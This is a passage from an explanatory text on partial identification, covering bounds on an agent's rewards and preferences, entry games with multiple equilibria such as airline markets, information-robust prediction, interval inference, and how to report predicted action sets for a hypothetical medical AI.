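where k measures how consistently the agent picks the better action. If an agent chooses A 73% of the time, the left side is about 1. An observer who assumes that k is 1 concludes that A is worth 1 more than B, while one who assumes that k is 2 concludes that the difference is 0.5. Now suppose B becomes more valuable by 0.8. The first observer predicts that the agent will still choose A 55% of the time, but the second predicts only 35%.

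This qualifies the earlier result about fixed subsidies. In the standard model of the firm, the analyst measures all payoffs in units of the spread of the random terms, which serves the same purpose as fixing k. A subsidy of a known amount of money therefore gives a unique prediction only if the analyst also knows how much money one unit is worth.

A wrong assumption about an agent's patience can exclude actions the agent would take from the predicted set. Suppose an agent always chooses a task worth 1 now over a second task worth r two steps later. If its discount factor is 0.9 per step, then 0.9² × r is at most 1, so r is at most about 1.23. An observer who assumes this discount factor will predict that the agent prefers a task worth 2 to the second task when both rewards are immediate. But if the discount factor is actually 0.5, r could be as high as 4, and the agent might choose the second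 task. The past choices fit both discount factors, so the observer can't detect the error from them.

To be safe, the observer can keep every discount factor that seems plausible and combine the resulting sets. They can also allow for imperfect choices by assuming only that the demonstrator's expected reward is at most some amount t below the best possible, which is one option in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). If t is 0.2, the operator who always took the lift to the storeroom might value the lobby up to 0.2 more than the storeroom.

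### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Someone who needs to act on a partly known reward function can't always wait for better data. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and treat it as correct. These algorithms don't indicate how bad the result could be if a different reward function is the true one.

Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions that fit all the data and assumptions, and let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. The robust choice is the x that minimises

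max L(r, x), taken over all r in 𝓡.

Suppose a company wants the delivery robot to steer itself as its operator would want. The terrace could be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the lobby is worth 0.4. Compared with the better route, the robot loses at most 0.4 if it takes the lift (when the terrace is worth 0) and at most 0.6 if it takes the ramp (when the terrace is worth 1), so the lift is more robust. Choosing at random, with a 60% chance of taking the lift, is better still, because the expected loss is then at most 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4 if the terrace is worth 0, and 0.4 × 0.6 if it is worth 1).

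An algorithm that picked an arbitrary valid reward function might give the terrace a value of 0.1. It would then send the robot down the ramp every time, with a possible loss of 0.6.

Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. Here it is 0.24. If it is too large, the company needs more feedback, such as the operator's answer to a direct question about the terrace.

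This measure also addresses a limitation of the framework of Skalse and colleagues, in which data are either sufficient or insufficient. If the terrace were worth between 0.39 and 0.41, different valid reward functions would make different routes best, so the data would count as insufficient. But the wrong route would be at most 0.01 worse, a loss the company could reasonably ignore. An observer trying to predict the operator can't ignore the ambiguity, because the operator might still choose either route.

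The most robust estimate of a preference shouldn't be mistaken for a prediction either. If the preference gap is between −0.4 and 0.6, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.1, which can be wrong by up to 0.5. It is positive only because the interval extends further above zero than below it, so it is no evidence that the operator will take the lift. The estimate may even be a value that no reward function in the set assigns. For example, if the terrace could be worth only 0 or 1, the most robust estimate would be 0.5.

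## Several agents and more than one equilibrium

A shopper choosing between coffee and tea can respond to prices without considering other shoppers, but a firm deciding whether to enter a market also has to consider its rivals, because a market that is profitable for one firm may not be profitable for two. Rival firms, like the two drivers who each wanted the emptier road, can have more than one equilibrium, which is a set of choices where nobody would gain by changing only their own.

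### The entry game

Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to open a cinema in a small town. A cinema earns 2 if it has no competitor and loses 1 if it has one, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Firm 1 opening and firm 2 staying out is an equilibrium, because firm 1 would give up 2 by leaving and firm 2 would lose 1 by entering. The reverse is an equilibrium for the same reason. The profits alone don't determine which of the two will happen.

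Now suppose an observer knows the profits in a large number of towns:

| Type of market | Share of markets | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Only firm 1 can profit | 20% | firm 1 alone |
| Both can profit, even together | 20% | both firms |
| Neither can profit | 30% | no firm |
| Room for either firm but not both | 30% | firm 1 alone or firm 2 alone |

Suppose firm 1 gets a fraction s of the last group, the contested markets. The share of markets with firm 1 alone is then 0.2 + 0.3 × s, which lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The share with firm 2 alone lies between 0 and 0.3. The two shares always add up to 0.5, so the observer can predict that exactly half the markets will have one firm. The observer can also tell a resident that 70% of towns will have a cinema, but can give an investor in firm 1 only an interval.

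The single answers depend on the firms not choosing at random. The cinema game has a third equilibrium, in which each firm enters with probability 2/3. Entering then earns 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0 on average, the same as staying out. Exactly one firm enters with probability 4/9, both with probability 4/9, and neither with probability 1/9. If the firms randomised this way in every contested market, only 0.2 + 0.3 × 4/9 ≈ 33% of markets would have exactly one firm. Much of the applied work leaves such equilibria out, according to *Econometric analysis of games with multiple equilibria* (de Paula, 2012).

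### When the number of firms varies too

Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss (1990), studying car dealers, and Steven Berry (1992), studying airlines, predicted how many firms would enter a market instead of which ones. The number was the same in every equilibrium of their models, so they could use ordinary statistical methods.

This doesn't work when firms benefit from each other's presence. Two shops on an empty street may do well if both open but fail if only one opens. The equilibria are then two shops or none. An observer can still rule out exactly one shop opening.

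De Paula describes an example by Boyan Jovanovic in which even less is certain. Two firms have entry costs that are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each gets a benefit b, which is less than 1, only if both enter. Both staying out is always an equilibrium. Both entering is also an equilibrium if both costs are at most b, which has probability b². If b is 0.6, the share of markets that both firms enter could be anywhere from 0 to 36%.

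An observer who doesn't know b can't learn anything about it by treating "both" and "neither" as one outcome, because one or the other always happens. The upper limit on joint entry, b², is more useful. If both firms enter in 25% of markets, b² must be at least 0.25, so b is at least 0.5.

The number of firms can also differ between equilibria when some firms are stronger competitors than others. Suppose a large airline earns 1.5 on a route, minus 1 for each small rival there. A small airline earns 2, minus 1 if another small one is there and minus 3 if the large one is. The large airline alone is an equilibrium, because a small one would lose 1 by joining it. Two small airlines are also an equilibrium, because each earns 1 and the large one would lose 0.5 by entering.

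### Incomplete models

In the cinema table, the highest possible shares of the four outcomes add up to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3. Standard estimation methods need probabilities that add up to one, so economists used to add simplifying assumptions that removed the extra equilibria. Tamer (2003) analysed the model without those assumptions in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*.

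Tamer distinguishes incomplete models like this one from incoherent models, which are usually defined as allowing no outcome in some circumstances. For example, suppose firm 1 wants to open only where firm 2 does, and firm 2 wants to open only where firm 1 doesn't. Whatever they choose, one of them wants to change its choice. De Paula reports that Tamer allows any outcome in such cases.

Tamer shows that an incomplete model can still determine the firms' profits exactly. One way is to use a variable that affects only one firm. If a route is so far from firm 1's hubs that firm 1 would never fly it, firm 2's choices there depend only on what it would earn alone. The same holds for firm 1 on routes far from firm 2's hubs. The routes that both airlines serve then show how much each one's presence reduces the other's profits. But s is unknown even when profits are known exactly, so the prediction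 for a contested market remains a set.

When no variable is extreme enough for this argument, the data still rule out some theories about profits. If firm 1 is alone in 45% of markets, the profits in the table could be right, because they allow any share from 20% to 50%. If a theory also has 20% of markets where only firm 1 can profit, as in the table, but only 20% contested, it allows at most 40%, so the observer can reject it.

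### Airline routes and the Wright Amendment

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, applied this reasoning to data on 2,742 US routes from the second quarter of 2001. They treated American, Delta, United and Southwest as separate players and grouped the other carriers into two more, medium-sized airlines and small low-cost ones. With six players, a route has 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of airlines.

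For each combination, they calculated a lower and an upper limit on its probability. The lower limit is the probability that the combination is the only equilibrium, and the upper limit adds the probability that it is one of several. They kept the profit models whose limits were consistent with the observed frequencies. The rule for selecting an equilibrium could differ from route to route. This method gives an outer region because it checks each combination separately, without requiring the selection probabilities to add up to one.

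If all airlines affected their rivals equally, 84% of routes would have several equilibria that differed in which airlines served the route, but not in how many. When Ciliberto and Tamer let the effects differ, the number of airlines varied between equilibria on 52% of routes. They estimated that the presence of small low-cost carriers lowers rivals' profits by 14.6 to 19.6 units, compared with 8.8 to 10.9 for American. The estimated effect of distance on profits was between 4.4 and 7.0 when they assumed equal effects on rivals, and between 0.1 and 1.0 when they did not. These intervals also allow for sampling error.

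Ciliberto and Tamer then predicted the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that restricted flights from Dallas Love airport mostly to Texas and nearby states. They compared 93 routes from the airport with and without the law, and predicted that the probability that no airline serves a route would fall by 0.62 to 0.65. The selection rule doesn't affect this probability if competition only reduces profits, because a route then stays empty only when no airline could profit there alone.

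The predictions for individual airlines are less definite. The largest increase in the upper limit was about 0.47 among combinations that include Southwest, 0.46 among those that include American and 0.50 among those that include Delta. These figures measure how much more likely some outcomes could become, but don't guarantee that any particular airline will enter.

The law changed in October 2006, and Southwest began selling connecting or one-stop trips between Dallas Love and 43 cities outside the old area. Ciliberto and Tamer counted this as anecdotal support, but it isn't a direct test because non-stop flights to those cities remained illegal until 2014. They also worried that their method might overestimate the effects, because it treats each airline's wider network as fixed. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer later modelled entry and prices together in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline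 Markets* (2021). When they simulated a merger between American and US Airways, the results depended on what they assumed about the merged airline's characteristics.

### Assuming which equilibrium agents will choose

An analyst can get a single prediction by adding a selection rule. Estimating the rule may also show when agents tend to choose certain equilibria. Some equilibria seem more likely than others. The two shops both earn more if they open than if they stay shut, so one might expect them to open. De Paula mentions couples deciding who will take a job, and research on households supports the view that couples avoid an outcome if another would be better for both. But mutual benefit doesn't help predict what the cinemas will do, because each equilibrium favours a different firm.

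Researchers often can't test such a rule with the data. Suppose firm 1 is alone in 35% of markets, firm 2 is alone in 15%, both are present in 20% and neither is in 30%. The profits in the table fit these figures if the firms split the contested markets equally. A theory in which no market is contested also fits, with 35% of markets profitable only for firm 1 and 15% only for firm 2. A rule that gives firm 1 every contested market fits too, if 20% of markets are profitable only for firm 1, 15% are contested and 15% are profitable only for firm 2.

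These explanations imply different outcomes if towns start offering their sites to firm 2 first. Given the profits in the table, firm 2 could take over every contested market, and firm 1's share would fall from 35% to 20%. If no market is contested, the new order would change nothing.

An observer who knew the profits could work out that firm 1 won half of the contested markets in the past, but that split might change. De Paula cites the game theorist Roger Myerson, who argued that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them all to expect it, and so to play it. A policy announcement can do this without changing anyone's profits.

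A selection rule can sometimes be tested, though. Ciliberto and Tamer suggest estimating the model with the rule and checking whether the result lies in the set estimated without it. If the result lies outside that set, the rule or another assumption is false. If it lies inside, the rule could be right, but so could any other rule that fits the same data.

### When agents' information is unknown

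So far, each firm has known the other's profits. Firms often know less than this, and an observer rarely knows how much less.

Even one firm's behaviour can vary widely with its information. Suppose a firm would earn 1 in each of 40% of markets and lose 1 in each of the other 60%. If it can't tell which markets are profitable, it enters none, because it would lose 0.2 per market on average. With full information, it enters the profitable 40%.

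Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris found a way to cover every possibility between and beyond these two cases. Imagine an adviser who knows the true state of the market and privately recommends an action to each agent. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over states and actions that meets two conditions:

- each state is as likely as the agents thought before receiving any advice
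- no agent who hears a recommendation would expect to gain by doing something else.

The adviser is only a device for the calculation. *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information* (Gualdani and Sinha, 2023) restates Bergemann and Morris's 2016 theorem that these distributions are exactly the ones that could arise from some information the agents might have.

In the example, let g be the probability that the market is good and the firm enters, and b the probability that it is bad and the firm enters. Following advice to enter is worthwhile if g is at least b. Since g can't be more than 0.4, the firm enters between 0 and 80% of markets. It would reach 80% if a consultant recommended every good market and two thirds of the bad ones. Half of the recommended markets would then be good, so the firm would just break even. A partly informed firm can therefore enter twice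 as many markets as a fully informed one, which would enter only the 40% that are good.

With several agents, the adviser can also coordinate their actions, so the set includes the outcomes of every rule for selecting among equilibria. Gualdani and Sinha note that unknown information plays much the same role in their analysis as an unknown selection rule does in an entry game.

### Using past behaviour to limit what agents know

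Suppose the government introduces a tax of 0.2 on entry, so a good market earns 0.8 and a bad one costs 1.2. The firm now enters only if it thinks the market has at least a 60% chance of being good. If its information could be anything, it will enter between 0 and 67% of markets.

Past behaviour can narrow this interval if the firm's information stays the same. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, study such predictions for one or more agents. They show that finitely many linear inequalities describe the possible predictions when there are finitely many states, agents and actions. In Gualdani and Sinha's single-agent version, the analyst imagines that the agent makes the old and new decisions at the same time, using the same information.

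If the firm used to enter 70% of markets, it will enter at most 50% after the tax. It can't have had a 60% chance of success in all the markets it used to enter, because then 42% of all markets would be good (0.7 × 0.6), and only 40% are. If it used to enter 80%, it must have been breaking even each time it entered. The prediction is then a single number, 0%, because the firm will now stay out of every market.

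### The 2017 UK general election

Gualdani and Sinha used these methods to study how voters in England chose among five parties and not voting. In their model, voters know how far each party's views are from their own on the EU, taxes and social care, income inequality, and the general left–right scale. They may not know how much they would like a party's candidates or its policies on less familiar topics. The data come from the British Election Study's post-election face-to-face survey.

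Assuming all voters are fully informed, the survey shows that people are less likely to vote for a party the further it is from them on the EU, inequality and the left–right scale. Without this assumption, the interval for each of the four effects includes zero, so the data no longer prove that any one of these distances matters. They still rule out that voters prefer parties further from their own views on inequality.

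A simulation shows how badly assuming full information can distort an estimate. The true effect of a variable on choices was 1.3. When the simulated people had no information beyond their initial beliefs, an analyst who assumed full information would have estimated 15.2. Without that assumption, the identified set was every value from zero upwards, which includes the true effect but is uninformative.

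Gualdani and Sinha also estimated how vote shares would have changed if everybody had been fully informed:

| Choice | Share in the survey | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Did not vote | 17.2% | −15.9 to −3.5 |
| Conservative | 36.7% | −17.2 to −12.9 |
| Labour | 36.5% | −23.2 to −17.2 |
| Liberal Democrat | 6.4% | +12.3 to +16.7 |
| UKIP | 1.7% | −1.7 to +23.6 |
| Green | 1.6% | +14.6 to +17.8 |

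They conclude that the two largest parties benefit from voters' uncertainty. However, the model assumes that voters' hidden tastes have the same distribution for every party. This assumption tends to make the parties' shares more equal once voters know their tastes, so it may explain some of the small parties' large gains.

The model also assumes that people vote for the party they like best. Someone who prefers the Greens might instead vote for another party because they don't expect enough others to vote Green. Voters would then be playing a game with one another, which could have several equilibria. Only 2.2% of respondents said they had voted tactically, and Gualdani and Sinha left those respondents out.

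They then asked what would have happened if Labour had taken a more moderate position on taxes and social care, at 5 instead of 7 on a scale where 10 means much higher taxes and spending. Holding voters' information fixed, they found that Labour's share would have changed by between −36.5 and +1.6 percentage points. Because most of this interval is negative, Gualdani and Sinha see it as support for the claim that Labour's position won it votes. But the interval gives no probabilities. The data show that Labour could have gained at most 1.6 points by moderating its position, but they don't rule out the loss of every vote it had, which is the lower end of the interval.

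## Sampling error and probabilities within the set

Most of the bounds so far assume that the observer knows the distribution of the data exactly. In practice, the observer has only a sample, so both ends of the interval are estimates. The reported interval therefore has to allow for sampling error as well as the width of the identified set.

### The route app with 400 drivers

Suppose the planner surveys 400 randomly chosen drivers. Of these, 180 use the app and take the motorway, 60 use it and take another road, and 160 don't use it. The estimated lower end of the identified set is 180/400 = 0.45. The estimated upper end is 1 − 60/400 = 0.85, because the app users who take another road are the only drivers sure to avoid the motorway under the rule.

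Each estimate depends on a sample proportion p, whose standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/400). This is 0.0249 for the lower end and 0.0179 for the upper end. To allow for sampling error, the planner moves each end outwards by a multiple of its standard error. The multiple depends on what the interval should contain.

| What the interval should contain in 95% of samples | Standard errors added at each end | Interval |
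|---|---|---|
| The true share | 1.645 | 0.409 to 0.879 |
| The whole identified set | 1.96 | 0.401 to 0.885 |

Earlier methods aimed to cover the whole set. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, introduced the narrower interval, which aims to cover only the true share. An interval for the whole set can fail at either end, so the planner allows a 2.5% risk at each. But the true share can be close to only one end. If every non-user would avoid the motorway, the true share is 0.45, the lower end of the set, and the interval excludes it only if the estimated lower end is much too high. The upper end is more than 20 standard errors away, so the planner can allow the full 5% risk at the lower end. The same reasoning applies at the upper end, and the interval almost never excludes a true share near the middle.

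Imbens and Manski leave the choice between the two to the application. The difference is small here.

An observer who wants to rule out an action needs only one end of an interval. In the variation of the medical example where 90% of patients already had blood pressure 1, the preference gap was at least 0.4. With records of 100 patients per treatment, this lower end has a standard error of about 0.063. The observer can still rule out treatment 0 at 95% confidence, because 0.4 − 1.645 × 0.063 ≈ 0.30, which is above zero.

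### When the identified set is narrow

A margin of 1.645 standard errors is too small if the identified set is narrow compared with the sampling error. Suppose only 0.5% of drivers don't use the app, and half of all drivers use it and take the motorway. The set runs from 0.500 to 0.505, and each end has a standard error of 0.025. The interval can miss the true share on either side, and contains it in only about 92% of samples. It is also narrower than the usual 95% confidence interval for a city where everyone uses the app, even though missing data shouldn't make the answer more precise.

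Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiple C depend on the estimated width w and the larger of the two standard errors, s. For 95% confidence, C solves

Φ(C + w/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If w is zero, C is 1.96. It is 1.87 in the example with few non-users and 1.68 when the width equals one standard error. In the original survey, the width is 16 standard errors and C is 1.645.

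Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's proof relies on an unstated assumption that the estimate of the width is unusually accurate when the true width is close to zero. Surveys with missing answers meet this condition. For example, if every driver uses the app, every sample gives a width of exactly zero. The condition can fail when the two ends come from separate data, as when hospital B supplied the lower end of 0.65 and hospital A the upper end of 0.70. Sampling error could then make the estimated width far too large, or even negative.

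Stoye's alternative interval treats very small estimated widths as zero, which gives larger margins, and accounts for the correlation between the errors at the two ends. If the estimated lower end is far above the estimated upper end, his interval is empty, which he interprets as evidence against the assumptions.

### Where the probabilities come from

Unlike confidence intervals, Bayesian methods show which values within a range are more likely. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. As data accumulate, analysts with different priors normally come to agree on the value of a point-identified quantity, but they may agree only on the set of possible values for a partially identified one.

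In the route app example, the share under compulsory use is 0.45 + 0.40 × v, where v is the fraction of non-users who would take the motorway. The survey contains no information about v, so if the planner's beliefs about v don't depend on the other two numbers, the posterior for v is the same as the prior. A 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, then depends on the prior even with unlimited data.

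| Prior belief | 95% credible interval with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| All values of v equally likely | 0.46 to 0.84 |
| 95% sure that v is between 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| 95% sure that v is between 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| All divisions of probability among the eight driver types equally likely | 0.49 to 0.81 |

The priors in the first and last rows could both be called neutral, but they give different answers. In the last row, v is a weighted average of two unknown fractions, one for non-users who now take the motorway and one for those who don't. This average is close to 0 or 1 only if both fractions are close to that same value, so the middle of the set gets more probability.

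All four credible intervals lie inside the identified set. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that this pattern is general. In large samples, the set of values with the highest posterior density leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while a confidence set extends beyond it.

The two kinds of interval give different guarantees. The 95% credible interval contains the true share 95% of the time only on average over the values of v, weighted by the prior. With the prior in the first row, the interval misses the true share in nearly every large sample if v is 0.01 (a true share of 0.454), and almost always contains it if v is 0.5.

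### Arguments for and against a prior

A prior lets the planner make a single forecast, such as a 50% chance that the share will be above 0.65. Planners often need such a number to make a decision, and they can later score it against what happened. A set is harder to score, because a forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 1" is never wrong.

Probabilities also distinguish cases that have the same set of possible actions. Suppose the medical AI's preference gap lies between −0.01 and 0.99. An observer who uses only the set can't rule out treatment 0, but one who considers all values in the interval equally likely gives it a 1% chance. The data still exclude values when an observer uses a prior. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* finds that, as the sample grows, posterior probability vanishes exponentially fast outside the identified set and stays positive inside it.

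The objection is that the data can never correct the rest. The 1% comes entirely from the prior. If training tends to produce AIs with world models near the lower end, the true chance could be much higher, and more records from the same environment won't reveal this. Two planners with the priors in the second and third rows of the table would also continue to disagree, even with unlimited shared survey data.

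However, outcomes after the change can correct a prior. If many cities make the app compulsory, a planner can check past forecasts and learn which values of v are typical. A prior is therefore easier to justify when similar changes happen repeatedly than when an observer has to predict how one new AI system will act in a situation that has never occurred.

Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, avoid a prior for v by computing probabilities for the identified set instead of the true share. They draw the observed shares many times from a posterior, compute both ends of the set for each draw, and count how often the set has a given property. With 400 drivers, the probability that the whole set lies above 0.42 is about 89%, and at least part of it almost certainly does.

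These two numbers also give the range of probabilities that different priors could imply. Kline and Tamer explain a 2012 result by Toru Kitagawa, who kept one prior for the quantities the data determine and allowed a class of priors for the rest. The probability that the true share is above 0.42 then lies between 0.89 and 1. For a threshold of 0.65, in the middle of the set, it lies between 0 and 1, which doesn't help a planner who needs a forecast. Kitagawa continued this work with Raffaella Giacomini, and *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) lists their 2021 paper among the Bayesian methods that give valid confidence sets for the identified set.

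A 95% credible set for the identified set contains the whole identified set in 95% of the draws. For the route app, it is roughly the wider interval given earlier, 0.40 to 0.89. Because the data determine the identified set, the prior's influence on this interval is "washed away" in large samples (*Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, 2012). *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) recommends reporting such credible sets for models like the firm entry model, even though they may be wider than necessary.

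Kline and Tamer prove that, under certain conditions, these credible sets are also valid confidence sets in large samples. The conditions can fail, for instance when two equal bounds both determine the same end of the set.

### A neural network trained on random models

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, use a prior to avoid solving a new optimisation problem for every dataset. They train a neural network on artificial examples, each made in four steps:

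1. Draw a random causal diagram.
2. Draw random probabilities for the response types of its canonical model.
3. Generate a dataset from the model.
4. Compute the true answers to causal questions about it.

The network receives the dataset and a question, and divides probability among 50 equal bins between 0 and 1. Training rewards high probability on the bin that contains the true answer. After 3,000 rounds with 16 datasets each, the network can answer questions about new data without further training.

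Bellot and Dhir tested it on systems with two binary variables, such as app use and route, and compared it with Zhang and colleagues' sampler. That sampler needs a causal diagram, so they ran it for every possible diagram and combined the intervals. The average interval widths over 100 runs were as follows.

| Observations | Network | Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
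| 100 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The network took between 4 and 25 milliseconds per run, and the sampler took more than a second. Forty times as much data reduced the average width of the network's intervals by only 0.07, because most of the width comes from the identified sets. The sharp interval for the motorway share is as wide as the share of non-users if app use were compulsory, and as wide as the share of users if nobody used the app. These two widths add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 whatever the data. The sharp intervals for the experiment's other questions, about what the same person would do with and without the treatment, also have an average width of 0.5. Intervals that cover the whole identified set therefore can't have an average width below 0.5 on these questions.

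Bellot and Dhir prove in Theorem 1 that, as data increase without limit, a perfectly trained network's probabilities approach the prior restricted to the models that generate the observed distribution. In the route app example, some of these models have no hidden cause that affects both app use and route, so the share under compulsory use is exactly 0.75. In others, the app doesn't influence the route, so the share stays at its current 0.60. The network's forecast would therefore have spikes at 0.60 and 0.75, which come from the way Bellot and Dhir draw diagrams.

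### Does the 95% interval cover the set?

According to Theorem 2 of the same paper, a 95% credible set from the network's output will, in large samples, contain the whole identified set 95% of the time. This conflicts with both Moon and Schorfheide's finding and Theorem 1. If the network's probabilities settle on a distribution spread over the identified set, an interval with 95% of the probability generally leaves out part of the set, in which case it almost never contains the whole set in large samples.

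Bellot and Dhir's method allows the prior in the last row of the table of priors, which treats all divisions among the eight types as equally likely. Under this prior, the limiting 95% interval is 0.49 to 0.81 for the diagram in which the app may influence the route and a hidden cause may affect both. This is narrower than the identified set, which is 0.45 to 0.85. Adding the diagrams that produce the spikes would make the interval narrower still.

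The error is in the last step of the proof. Bellot and Dhir apply a theorem by Kline and Tamer about credible sets for the identified set. Those credible sets are built from probabilities for the identified set's two ends. Bellot and Dhir then treat the network's credible sets as equivalent, but these are built from probabilities for the answer to the question, which don't determine probabilities for the ends.

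Their experiments don't settle whether the credible intervals contain the whole set. In a test with a randomised offer of treatment, 95% credible intervals contained the true answer 90% of the time with 10 observations and 98.5% of the time with 400, averaged over randomly chosen systems. High average coverage of the true answer is no evidence that they do. If the systems come from the training prior, an exact 95% credible interval contains the true answer 95% of the time on average, even if it always misses answers near the ends of the set.

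Bellot and Dhir also claim that the interval containing 100% of the probability approaches the identified set. This avoids the conflict with Moon and Schorfheide, but it is hard to use. A network of this type gives every bin some probability, so its 100% interval is always 0 to 1, and the user has to decide which probabilities to ignore. Training a network to predict the two ends of the identified set directly would fit Kline and Tamer's theorem better, but someone would have to compute the sharp bounds for every training example.

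## Reporting the set and deciding with it

An observer who predicts an agent's possible actions usually does so for someone else, such as a hospital considering the medical AI or a regulator that has to approve it. These readers need to know how far they can trust the set and how to choose what to do if it contains more than one action.

### What a usable report contains

For the medical AI, a short report might look like this:

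- Query: the AI's preference gap between treatment 1 and treatment 0, for patients whose blood pressure a second drug sets to 1.
- Assumptions: the AI chooses the treatment it expects to work best, it wants the outcome in the records, and its beliefs about both treatments match the records.
- Set: −0.4 to 0.8.
- Sharpness: sharp, so only a new kind of data or a further assumption could narrow it.
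- Sampling error: with records of 100 patients per treatment, the 95% interval for the gap is −0.50 to 0.87.
- Actions ruled out: none.

Analysts should tell readers when a bound isn't sharp, because a better calculation might rule out an action that theirs leaves in. They should also explain how they found the bound, because random sampling, which Bellot and colleagues used for an AI with slightly wrong beliefs, can give an interval that is too narrow.

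When several sources contribute to a bound, the report should give the interval from each one. Manski (2026) gives an example in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* with three clinicians, whose records put the probability that a patient survives at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If their patients are alike, the probability must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The first clinician's interval is the shortest, but removing it would not change this result. A reader who distrusts the third clinician's records needs the separate intervals to work out that the range without those records is 0.4 to 0.6.

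### The same records under four assumptions

Readers may also disagree with the analyst's assumptions, so the report should show the set under weaker and stronger assumptions. The table does this for the medical AI. The gaps were derived in earlier sections and are all sharp.

| Assumption about the AI's beliefs | Preference gap | 95% interval with 100 patients per treatment | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
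| No information | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | nothing |
| Off by at most 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.9 | −0.70 to 0.97 | nothing |
| Match the records (a grounded agent) | −0.4 to 0.8 | −0.50 to 0.87 | nothing |
| Match the records, and no hidden cause affects both blood pressure and outcome | 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.65 | treatment 0 |

Each row adds to the assumption above it, so an AI that satisfies the assumption in one row also satisfies those in all the rows above. Moving down the table, both the set and the probability that the assumption is true can therefore only shrink. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that conclusions become less believable as the analyst assumes more.

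Only the last row produces a prediction, and it depends on a belief that the records can't confirm. That row excludes both the true model (gap 0.6) and the alternative model (gap −0.4), which the first three rows allow.

The law doesn't show which of two assumptions is more credible when neither includes the other. For example, one might be that the AI's beliefs are off by up to 0.1, and the other that the AI is grounded but pursues a slightly different goal. The law also doesn't measure how much credibility falls with each stronger assumption. Manski offers no scale for this, and he points out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". But people who disagree about stronger assumptions can still agree on a weaker one. If two safety teams disagree about whether the AI believes in a hidden cause, both can still accept the interval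 from −0.4 to 0.8.

### Intervals, lists and guarantees

The observer can state the same result as an interval, a list of possible actions, or a guarantee, and readers can misunderstand any of these.

The midpoint of the interval from −0.4 to 0.8 is 0.2, which is the gap for an AI that expects both treatments to work equally often among the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the second drug changes. Nothing in the records suggests that the AI expects this, so they don't justify taking 0.2 as the forecast and concluding that the AI will probably choose treatment 1.

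As a list, the result is "treatment 0 or treatment 1". Readers may assume that the two are equally likely, or that the observer has learned nothing. The list also leaves out how strong the AI's preference could be. The interval shows that if the hospital added a bonus of more than 0.4 to the AI's utility for choosing treatment 1, the AI would choose it in every valid model. Nobody could work this out from the list. The list also covers only decisions that appear in the records. If the AI could also refuse to treat a patient but has never done so, the observer's calculation doesn't include that option.

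In the variation where 90% of patients already had blood pressure 1, the observer can guarantee that the AI will not choose treatment 0. People may repeat this guarantee without its conditions, so it is more useful to include how wrong the assumptions can be before it fails. The lowest gap in this variation is 0.4, and it falls by 0.02 for every 0.01 of possible error in the AI's beliefs, so the guarantee holds for errors below 0.2. With records of only 100 patients per treatment, the limit is about 0.15.

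Readers can also misinterpret a missing guarantee. In the original example, the observer can't rule out treatment 0, but that isn't evidence that the AI will choose it.

### How people read ranges

Analysts often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a range, and others saw the estimate with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between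 the estimate alone and the range wasn't statistically significant.

When the researchers pooled all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. The researchers also tested this on the BBC News website, where some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered questions about the article, those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it just as much. These readers chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

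Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a survey experiment with 10,519 people. A range around a COVID-19 statistic may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it didn't affect trust in the source. Earlier studies had more mixed results. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of their participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

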